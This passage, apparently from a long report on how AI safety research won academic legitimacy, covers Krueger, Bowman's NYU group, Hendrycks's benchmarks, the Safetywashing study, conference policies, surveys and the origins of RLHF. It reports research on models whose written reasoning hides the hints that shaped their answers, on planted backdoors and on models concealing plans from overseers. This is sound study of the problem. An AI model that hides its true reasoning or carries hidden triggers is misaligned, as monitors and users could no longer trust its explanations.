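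This is fairly good evidence that an academic can help outsiders reach a mainstream audience. The experiments existed before Krueger arrived, and he helped present them in a form that reviewers could judge. Without him the team might still have got the paper accepted, since it already had a striking result on a standard benchmark.

The published paper was also narrower than the worry behind it. Much of the forum discussion was about a model that develops its own internal process for pursuing a goal and might deceive its operators, but Langosco and colleagues said they had not demonstrated such a process. Reviewers could accept that an agent ran past a coin without accepting any claims about deception or human extinction.

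### Why outsiders avoided conferences

Krueger wanted many more safety researchers to make this effort. In his 2023 LessWrong post *Publish or perish*, he condensed several conversations with researchers outside academia into a short dialogue. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. They also said that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, that they were too busy to learn, and that nobody wanted to. He suggested that funders might have to make their money depend on work that outsiders could read.

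Krueger added a more cynical explanation, that not publishing protects researchers from competition. Anyone interested in the subject has to ask them about it, and no stronger researcher comes along to show that their work is wrong or out of date. Several readers objected that anyone could read the posts for free. One thought it far more likely that people exaggerated the burden of academic writing because they found it boring. Krueger answered that he was describing what their behavior allowed them to avoid, not accusing anyone of bad motives.

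The best reply was that publishing takes time. One commenter estimated that getting results into a conference would halve the amount of research some people did, and that the harm would be greater if it changed what they chose to work on. The commenter also argued that a clear blog post could reach machine learning researchers just as well, and noted that neuroscientists sometimes said nobody outside their own circle and the referees had ever read their peer-reviewed papers so closely.

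Other commenters agreed with Krueger. One pointed out that most of the benefit of publishing goes to other people, so individuals will publish too little even when they judge their own interests correctly. The same commenter thought reviewers would quickly have dismissed some forum work for repeating earlier research. A reader who worked in mainstream machine learning replied to *Publish or perish* that they often found LessWrong posts even harder to understand than academic papers. They recommended posting papers online without submitting them to a conference.

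Much of this disagreement comes from the two sides wanting different things from publication. Someone who hopes to solve alignment within a few years has good reason to resent months of formatting and review. Krueger doesn't expect a solution, so he needs the discipline's support, and he can't get it from people who never see the work or don't trust where it appeared. A later reviewer of the post saw significant movement toward academic publishing over two years. A reader commenting at Transformer also asserted that most MATS scholars now publish at a main conference.

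### Bowman's group at New York University

Bowman studied language models at New York University (NYU) and belonged to an established research community in natural language processing, the study of how computers work with human language. He first approached his colleagues by pointing out a fault in their own work. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that researchers had become so wary of hype that they often understated what their best systems could do. False claims about a model's limits damage the field's credibility, which makes it harder to deal with present harms such as biased résumé screening. They also leave people less prepared for much more powerful systems.

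On the Alignment Forum, Bowman wrote that he meant the paper as an introduction to AI risk. From conversations at language conferences, he thought that a large majority of active researchers either didn't know the arguments or didn't see any connection with their own work. He admitted that the paper approached the subject in a slightly odd way, but the approach was well chosen, because his colleagues already believed in reporting results accurately and could agree with much of the paper before they had any view on catastrophe. ACL, a leading language conference, published the paper in May 2022.

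In a 2022 essay on an NYU website, Bowman wrote more directly that language research was feeding into technology with far more impact than the field was used to, and that the worst outcomes could be catastrophic. He announced a new group at the university and encouraged colleagues to consider these risks in their own research. In the Future of Life Institute's *Assistant Prof Samuel Bowman*, he suggested that future systems might be built from some of the same parts as current ones, so the failures of current models were worth finding.

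The NYU Alignment Research Group does experiments with language models and works closely with the university's language, data science and linguistics groups, so a student there could study safety without leaving a recognized field.

Bowman went on leave from NYU in 2022, the year the group started. According to his homepage, he led it from 2022 to 2024 and now works on technical AI safety at Anthropic. On an older page, he wrote that he was spending most of his leave running a research group at the company while still advising research at NYU. So the group's founder was also working at an AI lab for most of the time he led it.

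The group was still active in July 2026, when it joined a Microsoft program that works with outside researchers to find weaknesses in AI systems. NYU (2026) announced that Microsoft had given the group an unrestricted $25,000, about 1% of the yearly funding the Berkeley center received from Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant. The announcement still lists Bowman as a leader alongside the computer scientist He He, but Bowman's account of when he stopped is probably more reliable.

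### Whether a model's explanation is true

The group's best-known work is about chain of thought, the written reasoning that Shah and Dragan want developers to keep readable. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin, Julian Michael, Ethan Perez and Bowman asked whether this reasoning reveals what led to a model's answer.

They added something to the prompt that should not affect the answer but might. In one version, they showed the model several worked multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A, then asked a new question whose right answer might be B. In another, the user mentioned a guess at the answer. If the model switched to A or to the user's guess, the researchers could be fairly sure that the addition was the cause, and could check whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it.

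They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of difficult question. When the added material pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers and systematically failed to mention the material that had influenced them. In a separate test of social bias, the models gave answers that fitted stereotypes and justified them on other grounds. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls the paper the foundational demonstration of this problem in modern language models.

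Two months later, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic published *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They altered or cut short a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changed. In 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and others at Anthropic published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, whose title echoes the NYU paper's. They put hints in questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Anthropic also included a test of this kind in its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

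A university paper therefore led to tests of a released product, or at least came before them. But it is hard to say how much difference the university made, because Bowman and Perez already worked at Anthropic and had also co-written Lanham's paper. Two months is also very little time to design and run a different study in response to a paper, so the two projects probably developed side by side. The idea reached the lab mainly because the same people worked in both places. Finding the weakness also didn't remove it, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with it.

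Researchers still disagree about what such tests measure. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites the NYU paper, and its title states the pessimistic view. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful, meaning true to how the model reached its answer, even when it doesn't mention the hint. People also leave things out when they explain a decision, and the reasons they do give may still have mattered. This objection weakens the claim that written reasoning is worthless, but it is less reassuring for anyone who relies on that reasoning to catch a model misbehaving, because the model could leave out exactly what they need to see.

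### Independence, access and students

Krueger can tell an audience, without contradicting his employer's business plan, that humanity may have to give up much of AI for a long time. Bowman works for a company that sells AI, and companies may review what their researchers publish. Lab employees can still criticize their employers. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned about the race between companies, and key staff who remained there publicly endorsed his warning, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Academics aren't wholly independent either, since many rely on the same few donors.

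A job at an AI company offers more access to models, though perhaps less than outsiders imagine. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models, but some company employees reported having little more access than academics. Neither group's best-known paper needed this extra access. Each training run in the coin experiment took about 30 hours on a single graphics chip, and Turpin and his co-authors mostly needed to send prompts to models and read the replies. University groups can find faults this way, but someone at the company has to change the training to correct them in a commercial model.

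NYU lost an adviser when Bowman moved. On NYU's *Advising and Admissions*, he told applicants that he wasn't recruiting students for 2023–24 or 2024–25 and suggested other faculty in the group. Having those other professors probably explains why the group survived. Krueger's move from Cambridge to Montreal was less of a loss to the academic route, because he is still a professor and can train new students. But a group that depends on one professor could disappear quickly if that person joined a company.

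### Bengio's call to leave the labs

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning in Montreal, instead thinks safety researchers should leave frontier AI companies. On October 8, 2026, Transformer published his open letter, "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies." Bengio (2026) addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had once played down his colleagues' warnings because he didn't want to believe his life's work could do harm.

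Bengio argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that each company, or the United States, must build the most powerful systems before a less responsible rival does. He also doubted that governments would regulate in time. He conceded that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public, but he asked them to consider whether they wanted to be part of the effort at all.

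Bengio's alternative was LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. Bengio is more hopeful than Krueger about a technical solution, although both want AI development to slow down.

Bengio's argument is a problem for any university group that counts a graduate's job at a lab as a success. Eight of the Berkeley center's 20 known graduates went to large AI companies, and Bowman, a professor, made the same choice. If safety staff can't change what a company does, they achieve little there and may make the company look more careful than it is. The objection is that the companies would carry on without them, with fewer people inside who look for faults or argue for delay. Which side is right depends on how often safety staff change a decision, which outsiders rarely get to see.

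Other academics also called for restraint that autumn. In September, Bengio warned in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that companies were racing to build more powerful systems without convincing ways to make them safe. Five days after his open letter, he and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Krueger had hoped for this kind of support, but it may not be enough. By Bengio's account, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic gave speeches to the Security Council that were very similar to his, but their companies kept racing.

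No researcher at a lab appears to have published a direct reply to Bengio's letter. Joe Benton, one of the Anthropic researchers who had tested whether models reveal their reasoning, left the company's safety team about six weeks before the letter. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He chose METR over returning to a university because there he could still examine the companies' systems without working for any of them.

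## Whether machine learning has changed what it counts as legitimate research

Krueger and Bowman tried to win over their colleagues with papers, talks and essays. Dan Hendrycks, the CHAI alumnus who founded the Center for AI Safety, has tried problem lists, tests and prize money. Oliver Z, who was hiring for the nonprofit, wrote that it wanted most machine learning researchers to know the arguments about risks from AI, and a significant proportion of them to work directly on safety. Surveys and conference programs give a rough idea of how far the field has moved toward that goal.

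### A list of problems for students

People had long complained that alignment problems were too vague for a PhD student to work on. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), written by four researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, was an attempt to supply better ones. It describes four areas that they considered ready for research.

Robustness is the ability to cope with rare events and deliberate attacks. A self-driving car, for example, should ignore a stop sign a traffic officer is holding upside down. Monitoring means detecting misuse and hidden faults. An attacker might secretly train a face-recognition system to open a door for anyone wearing a certain piece of jewelry but otherwise behave normally. Alignment covers goals that are hard to specify. In one boat-racing game, an AI agent got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting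 other boats. Systemic safety uses machine learning against wider dangers, such as cyberattacks.

Hendrycks and his co-authors explained why each problem mattered and suggested projects that someone could start within a few years. For hidden faults, they proposed a contest in which some researchers plant the faults and others try to find them. CHAI's main idea, that a machine should allow for its ignorance of the true objective, was one of dozens of suggestions.

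They also argued that safety research should start early, citing a report for the US Defense Department that found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. They didn't trust competition or regulation alone to ensure safety. Boeing took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors, and two crashes killed 346 people.

The paper deliberately said little about human extinction. In a later post on a forum for effective altruists, Hendrycks explained that he and his co-authors had written for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The post revisited many of the same problems in terms of that risk. For example, the paper said that honest models help the people who monitor them know when to trust them,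 while the post said that honesty would make it harder for a model to hide a plan until people could no longer stop it.

This was a sensible way to recruit people who would have rejected the forum version, but it makes the results hard to interpret. Someone who works on making models honest may have accepted the problem without accepting the worry behind it. Hendrycks thought researchers would be much easier to interest in some of his topics than in others. He expected the discipline to take up honesty soon, while only a handful of people were studying how to make machines averse to gaining power.

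### How a benchmark steers a field

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, usually a fixed set of questions or tasks that produces a single score. The most famous one, ImageNet, tests whether a program can identify what is in a photograph. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls ImageNet inseparable from the deep learning revolution of the 2010s, when companies competed fiercely on tasks such as classifying dog breeds.

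In the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside explain how to build a benchmark that influences other researchers. The designer starts with a vague idea, such as honesty, and looks for a small task that captures much of it. The task has to be hard for current models, because researchers who see a score of 90% assume little remains to be done. The designer then releases easy-to-use data and code, along with a simple method and a slightly better one to show that progress is possible.

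A student can now try to beat the better method, and reviewers can check the result without holding any opinion about the future of AI. Later papers report scores on the same benchmark so that readers can compare them with earlier results, which makes the most popular benchmarks even more popular.

Hendrycks and Woodside also recommend that a test have enough questions to detect an improvement of 1%, which usually means a few thousand. If a model has an even chance of getting each question right, luck alone would typically move its score by about 5 percentage points on a test of 100 questions, so nobody could tell whether a gain of one point was real. On a test of 2,500 questions, luck would move the score by about 1 point.

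Most benchmarks have little influence, because one serious flaw can put people off using them. Hendrycks and Woodside name six things a benchmark needs, including low cost, ease of use and a clear link to a real problem. If each had an 80% chance of being good enough, only about 26% of benchmarks would have all six (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

Until recently, the discipline also gave researchers little credit for building tests. Vanschoren reports in *Benchmarking (in) AI research* that only 4 of the 1,903 papers accepted in 2021 introduced new datasets, and only 10 introduced benchmarks. NeurIPS then created a separate track for such papers. Vanschoren's reasons for the track concerned the quality of machine learning research in general, since researchers were testing most algorithms on toy problems and biased data. But the track also helped anyone who wanted to make a safety problem respectable by writing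 a test for it.

### Prizes and workshops

The Center for AI Safety also paid people to take part. Its *CAIS Field Building* lists three events from 2022: a contest at NeurIPS to detect hidden functions like the one triggered by jewelry, prizes for robustness papers at a computer vision conference, and a safety workshop at NeurIPS. The workshop offered $100,000 in prizes, half for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk. The nonprofit has also offered a free online course, $2,000 scholarships for students who find a research mentor, and free use of a computing cluster.

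It then put more money into benchmarks. *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* offered $50,000 to $100,000 for a good idea, even without a finished paper. A later competition, SafeBench, attracted nearly 100 submissions and awarded $250,000 to eight winners, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. SafeBench drew few submissions compared with NeurIPS, but hundreds of researchers can work on a single widely used benchmark.

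The nonprofit didn't expect any single event to change many careers. When it estimated the value of the contest on hidden functions, it assumed that about 2% of the later research by the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered would shift toward the subject. This was a guess made for planning, and checking it would require comparing the entrants' papers from before and after the contest, preferably alongside those of similar researchers who didn't enter.

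### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Three years after the problem list, Hendrycks and his colleagues examined a weakness in the method. A company could train a larger model, get a higher score on a safety benchmark, and advertise the increase as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) investigates which benchmarks make this possible.

They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on the same scale and used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so it was a reasonable summary of how capable each model was. If B is the table of scores and PC₁ the list of weights, model i has the capability score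 (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. They used Spearman's correlation, which, when no two models tie, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose there are five models, and the safety ranking is the same as the capability ranking except that the top two have changed places and so have the bottom two. Four models have then moved by one rank, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and exactly opposite rankings give −100%.

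For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues therefore treated a safety benchmark with a similar figure as mostly another test of ability. They regarded anything under 40% as low. A selection of their results shows how much the benchmarks varied (a higher score on the benchmark always means a safer model):

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
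|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of reply people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
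| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks in the study largely tracked how capable the models were. The amount of computing used to train a model predicted many of these scores about as well as its capability did. A company could therefore improve its scores on TruthfulQA or ETHICS by making its models more capable, which it was going to do anyway. More capable models did worse on the benchmarks with negative figures, so companies won't solve those problems just by building bigger models.

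It's hard to tell in advance which kind a benchmark is. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which Open Philanthropy also used for its forecasts, but this score also rewards knowing more. Suppose one model is always 90% sure and is right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 and the second has 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Lower is better, so the more knowledgeable model gets the better score. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between the Brier score and accuracy across language models, but only 20.1% with a purer measure of calibration.

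Warnings from a benchmark's designers don't prevent this kind of mistake. BBQ, a test for social bias, has a set of questions with clear factual answers, which its designers included as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that reveal bias. Scores on that set had a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a measure of safety.

These results are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to make AI safer by making safety benchmarks popular. A benchmark can attract many researchers and still direct them to work that the companies would have done anyway. Ren and colleagues recommend that designers report how closely a new safety benchmark tracks capability, and look for properties that don't improve with scale. This would take little effort, and reviewers could insist on it.

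The study partly criticized Hendrycks's own work, since he had helped create ETHICS. He had also helped create MACHIAVELLI and WMDP, which did well in the study. The researchers had a stake in some of the results, but they used the same calculation for every benchmark and published their code.

Researchers also can't tell from a correlation across models whether a particular technique makes a particular model safer. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can use the Brier score to compare techniques on a single model, but they expect people to stop doing so once a benchmark becomes popular. And a problem that shrinks as models improve may still be dangerous if it never fully disappears.

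Their harshest conclusion, that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for research, is stronger than their evidence supports. They listed the King Midas argument, which Russell uses to explain the danger of fixed objectives, among "dubious intuitive arguments." But they tested alignment with MT-Bench and a website where people vote for the chatbot reply they like better. Neither test has much to do with how a powerful machine would pursue an incomplete objective. The researchers acknowledge that if such cases persist as models improve, the existing benchmarks don't capture them.

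*Safetywashing* also gives three reasons why capabilities work gets called safety research: people assume that anything from a well-known safety researcher must be about safety, companies want to look responsible, and applicants want grants. Counting papers that call themselves safety research could therefore overstate the discipline's interest in safety. The mislabeling also suggests that attitudes have changed, because people would have no reason to use the label unless it brought money or respect.

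### What happened when NeurIPS required impact statements

Hendrycks could only encourage people to think about risk, but a conference can require it. In 2020, NeurIPS required all authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, covering good and bad consequences for society. The idea came from computer scientists who wanted peer reviewers to consider the harm research might do. They were concerned with many kinds of harm, and losing control of AI was at most a small part of that concern.

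*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the proceedings. They averaged 169 words. Some said only "Not applicable," while the longest, in the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, was 4,337 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which the rules allowed for theoretical work. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers.

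Authors tended to write more about benefits than harms. On average, a statement contained 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative." Privacy, fairness, robustness and safety were common subjects. Word counts can't show whether a discussion is careful or routine, so Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the statements closely for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Some statements gave detailed examples, such as how a method might affect parole decisions. Others named a broad area that the work would affect without explaining how, or left out negative consequences.

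The organizers had made the task harder with ambiguous rules. They wrote that they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also that they might reject papers on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara and colleagues describe a survey of 50 researchers in which respondents showed "nonchalance" about the requirement and saw it as a burden, although most had spent less than two hours on it.

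In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a required checklist, which asked authors whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. The chairs explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility.

The experiment shows that a conference can get almost everyone to write about the consequences of their research, but that making them care is much harder. Authors had little reason to write well, since a frank account of possible harm could only hurt a paper's chances of acceptance. Yet even among theory papers, where authors could easily have opted out, 75% included something. By 2020, most machine learning researchers evidently accepted that consequences were a proper subject for a technical paper, or at least didn't think it worth objecting.

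### Tracks for alignment papers

A dedicated conference track makes a bigger difference to a researcher's career than a required paragraph, because it produces publications. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the main general AI conferences, had a special track on alignment at its 2025 meeting. AAAI wrote that it aimed to treat alignment problems as fundamental research questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research." Submissions go through the usual process, but the track has its own review criteria, which could help counter reviewers' bias toward familiar questions.

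The track continued at the 2026 conference, where one session covered the safety, oversight and governance of advanced AI. According to AAAI's *AIA track oral talks 1* (2025), the talks included one on detecting flawed reasoning, one on systems for reporting harms from general-purpose AI, and one on catching companies that split up their computing to avoid regulation. The highest paper number on the schedule is at least 696, so the track received about 700 or more submissions if AAAI numbered them in order. That is only a rough estimate, and it doesn't measure how many submissions were good or came from people new to the subject.

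AAAI invited papers for the 2027 track with the same stated goal. The topics include what happens to alignment when many AI systems and organizations act together, and how widespread use of AI affects jobs and institutions. The track covers a broader subject than CHAI did when it started in 2016.

A special track could also keep alignment separate. AAAI published the 2025 alignment papers in a different issue from the main technical program, so a computer vision researcher can ignore them as easily as before. But a hiring committee will see an AAAI paper on a candidate's record, and legitimacy in academia is mostly that kind of recognition.

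### What researchers say in surveys

The longest record of researchers' opinions comes from AI Impacts, which surveys authors who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 70% of respondents to the group's 2023 survey thought AI safety research should have a higher priority than it did, about the same as in 2022. In 2016, the figure was 47%, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which also reports on a separate survey of machine learning researchers in which 68% wanted a higher priority for safety.

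As of October 2025, the 2023 survey was the latest in the series listed on AI Impacts' blog. It had 2,778 respondents, far more than most expert surveys. But it is now three years old, and AI systems have improved so much since then that opinion may have changed a lot.

In its question, AI Impacts defined safety research fairly strictly, as work aimed mainly at reducing risks beyond what more capable systems would achieve anyway. Under that definition, someone who improved a model's TruthfulQA score by making the model larger would not have done safety research.

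Even so, respondents can easily say that safety deserves more attention when nobody asks them what should get less. Respondents also judge safety against its priority at the time, which changes. A researcher who thinks safety should receive 5% of the discipline's effort would answer "more" when it receives 1% and "about the same" if it later reaches 5%. Safety research probably grew between 2016 and 2023, so the rise from 47% to 70% may understate how much opinion changed.

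Researchers can support safety research without sharing the worries of the people who founded the field. They might want more work on reliable software, for example, but think that most talk of AI disaster is confused. In the same 2023 survey, almost 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research "almost entirely" or "to a large extent," though respondents may have been thinking of the general public.

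Hendrycks's nonprofit wanted most researchers to know the arguments, but the evidence suggests that many do not. Respondents to the survey published in 2021 reported moderate familiarity with AI safety on average. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many machine learning experts have had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. Those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about a catastrophe.

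The paper suggests that this gap in knowledge affects how people judge the risk, which would be a good argument for teaching more researchers about AI safety. But people's opinions of the risk could instead affect how much they learn. Those who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and those who find the subject silly will stop after one article. A better test would measure researchers' opinions, give a course to a randomly chosen half of them, and measure everyone's opinions again some months later.

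Percentages also don't show how researchers reason. Vael Gates, another of CHAI's former PhD students, held structured interviews with around 100 AI experts and had them explain their views on AI risk. Such interviews can show which step of an argument someone rejects, which is useful to anyone trying to persuade them. They are less useful for tracking change, unless someone asks a similar group the same questions years later.

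### How much research is about safety

Researchers' opinions matter less than what they spend their time on, but work on safety is hard to count, mainly because nobody agrees on what qualifies. At NeurIPS in 2020, authors chose "social aspects of machine learning" as the main subject of 77 of the 1,898 accepted papers, or 4%. That category was not limited to safety, and it could also have missed safety work, since a paper on making a game-playing agent avoid side effects could easily have gone under reinforcement learning.

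The definition matters even more for later years. Hendrycks's four areas include robustness to attacks, which many machine learning researchers were already studying. Safety would look like a major part of the discipline if all of that work were counted, but tiny if the count included only papers on machines that might deceive people or resist correction. Measuring change would require applying the same rule to every year, and a rule based on authors' own labels would also pick up the relabeling that Ren and colleagues describe.

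The size of AAAI's alignment track therefore indicates demand, but not alignment's share of the discipline's work. Several hundred papers is a lot for a subject that most academics ignored ten years earlier. Some of them would have gone to another track if this one hadn't existed.

### How much changed before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, while NeurIPS was meeting in New Orleans and just before the safety workshop there. Millions of people soon saw what language models could do. Later changes in machine learning could be due to the technology, with little help from alignment centers, so earlier changes are better evidence of other causes.

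In the surveys, nearly all of the rise in support for safety research came before ChatGPT's release. Support had already reached 68% in the survey published in May 2021. That paper warned that the difference from 2016 might be partly due to different definitions of AI safety, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The 2022 and 2023 figures are easier to compare because they come from the same series. AI Impacts ran the 2022 survey a few months before ChatGPT's release, and a year later the share who wanted safety prioritized more had barely changed.

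Mainstream conferences were also accepting safety papers before ChatGPT. ICML published the experiment with misplaced coins in 2022, and ACL published Bowman's argument about underclaiming. Hendrycks's problem list and NeurIPS's impact statements came even earlier. Safety efforts became more organized after ChatGPT. AAAI, a major conference, gave alignment its own track, SafeBench launched, and hundreds of experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's best-known project, a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

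The change came early, but that doesn't mean university alignment groups caused it. AI systems were improving quickly before ChatGPT, and people in the field noticed first. It is no coincidence that the longest impact statement in 2020 accompanied GPT-3. Systems already in use were also doing visible harm, which Ashurst and colleagues cite as a reason for the wave of ethics rules at conferences. Researchers who wanted more work on safety in 2021 may have been thinking of biased software or self-driving cars.

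Companies also had a large influence. Around a third of NeurIPS papers in 2020 had authors from both universities and industry, and 13% had at least one author from Google. Two of the four people who wrote the problem list worked at Google and OpenAI. When a lab hires a safety team and its members publish with professors, academics may come to see the subject as respectable because the labs do. Companies have clearly influenced the discipline too, although the academic route is based on the assumption that influence runs mainly from the discipline to companies.

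CHAI's papers may have helped make safety respectable, as the center believes, but the surveys and conference programs cannot separate CHAI's effect from these other influences. Comparing Berkeley with similar universities that had no alignment group might help. If CHAI changed minds, machine learning professors at Berkeley should have become interested in safety earlier than their counterparts elsewhere. The comparison would have to leave out CHAI's own members, and it would have to start before 2016 because Berkeley may already have been unusual by then.

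### Critics of the field-building effort

Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors have argued that AI safety has a closed culture, rooted in effective altruism, that sustains itself through its own forums, career advice, forecasts and prize competitions. On this view, people who fund a large prize attract talent, but they also decide which problems count as safety and who has made progress on them, and newcomers learn to share their assumptions.

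The Center for AI Safety's activities give this criticism some support. Its staff chose the categories for its competitions, and half of the prize money at its NeurIPS workshop was for papers that discussed existential risk. Authors could dispute that AI posed such a risk, but they had to engage with the idea, so the prizes rewarded attention to one kind of danger over others.

In the nonprofit's defense, it was trying to open the subject up. A public contest with a clear scoring rule is more open than a forum where newcomers have to learn a special vocabulary, and anyone can build on a published benchmark. Schmidt Sciences, which sponsored SafeBench, is a philanthropy outside the usual circle of effective altruist donors. *Safetywashing*, which came from Hendrycks's own nonprofit, criticizes ideas popular among effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Every academic field has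 people who decide what is worth funding, but in most fields they don't all depend on a few donors with similar views. Ahmed's criticism should therefore weaken as conferences like AAAI take over more of the judging.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) objects instead that the field was never as small as its founders thought. It systematically reviews AI safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed, to identify the risks they address at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning, and the remedies they propose. The review emphasizes how broad this work already is. Much of it concerns practical problems that engineers would recognize whatever their views on human extinction.

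If they are right, university alignment centers can't take credit for making safety research legitimate in general, because much of it already was. Presenting the subject as mainly about extinction would also be a mistake, since this could drive away people who already do useful work. Hendrycks seems to have reached a similar conclusion when he kept extinction in the background of his problem list, though he did so to recruit people to work on it.

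The review's method somewhat favors its conclusion. Peer-reviewed papers are ones that reviewers accepted, so a review based on them will mostly find work that the discipline already approved of. The review partly made up for this by following citations to newer work that had not yet been peer reviewed.

Defenders of a narrower definition can also reply that researchers could do a lot of safety work without studying the worst dangers. Thousands of people could work on making image classifiers reliable while almost nobody worked on machines that seek power, which was the situation Hendrycks described in his forum post. The best sign that the discipline had accepted alignment itself would be a growing number of papers on problems like power-seeking by researchers who had never worked with CHAI, taken money from the usual donors or posted on the forums.

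## How human-feedback research reached deployed products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest case of alignment research that ended up in products. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in June 2017, ten months after Russell's center opened at Berkeley. By the end of 2022, OpenAI itself had used it to train ChatGPT.

### Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip

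Programmers usually train a reinforcement learning agent by writing a reward function. In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a reward function for scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks that people can't specify or even demonstrate but can recognize when done well. They also had a safety motive, citing Russell and Bostrom on machines whose objectives differ from people's. They thought that communicating goals better would be a significant step toward solving that problem.

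The agent acts in a simulated world, at first more or less at random. A person watches pairs of one- or two-second clips of its behavior and picks the better one, calls a tie or says the two can't be compared. A neural network called a reward model learns from these choices to predict which behavior the person will prefer. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to score highly on the reward model. These steps run at the same time, and clips of the new behavior go back to the person.

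The reward model gives each moment a score. If the scores in the first clip add up to R₁ and those in the second to R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Suppose the totals are 3 and 1. The formula then gives about an 88% chance that the person prefers the first clip. If they do, the prediction error is small (−ln 0.88 ≈ 0.13) and the scores barely change. If they prefer the second, the error is much larger (−ln 0.12 ≈ 2.1), and training pushes the two totals toward each other. Chess ratings use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins. People make careless mistakes even when the choice is obvious, so the researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random, which lowers the 88% to 84%.

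In the best-known experiment, the team taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward formula. After 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. With 800 comparisons they taught another simulated robot to run on one leg, and with about 1,300 they taught an agent in a driving game to keep level with the other cars.

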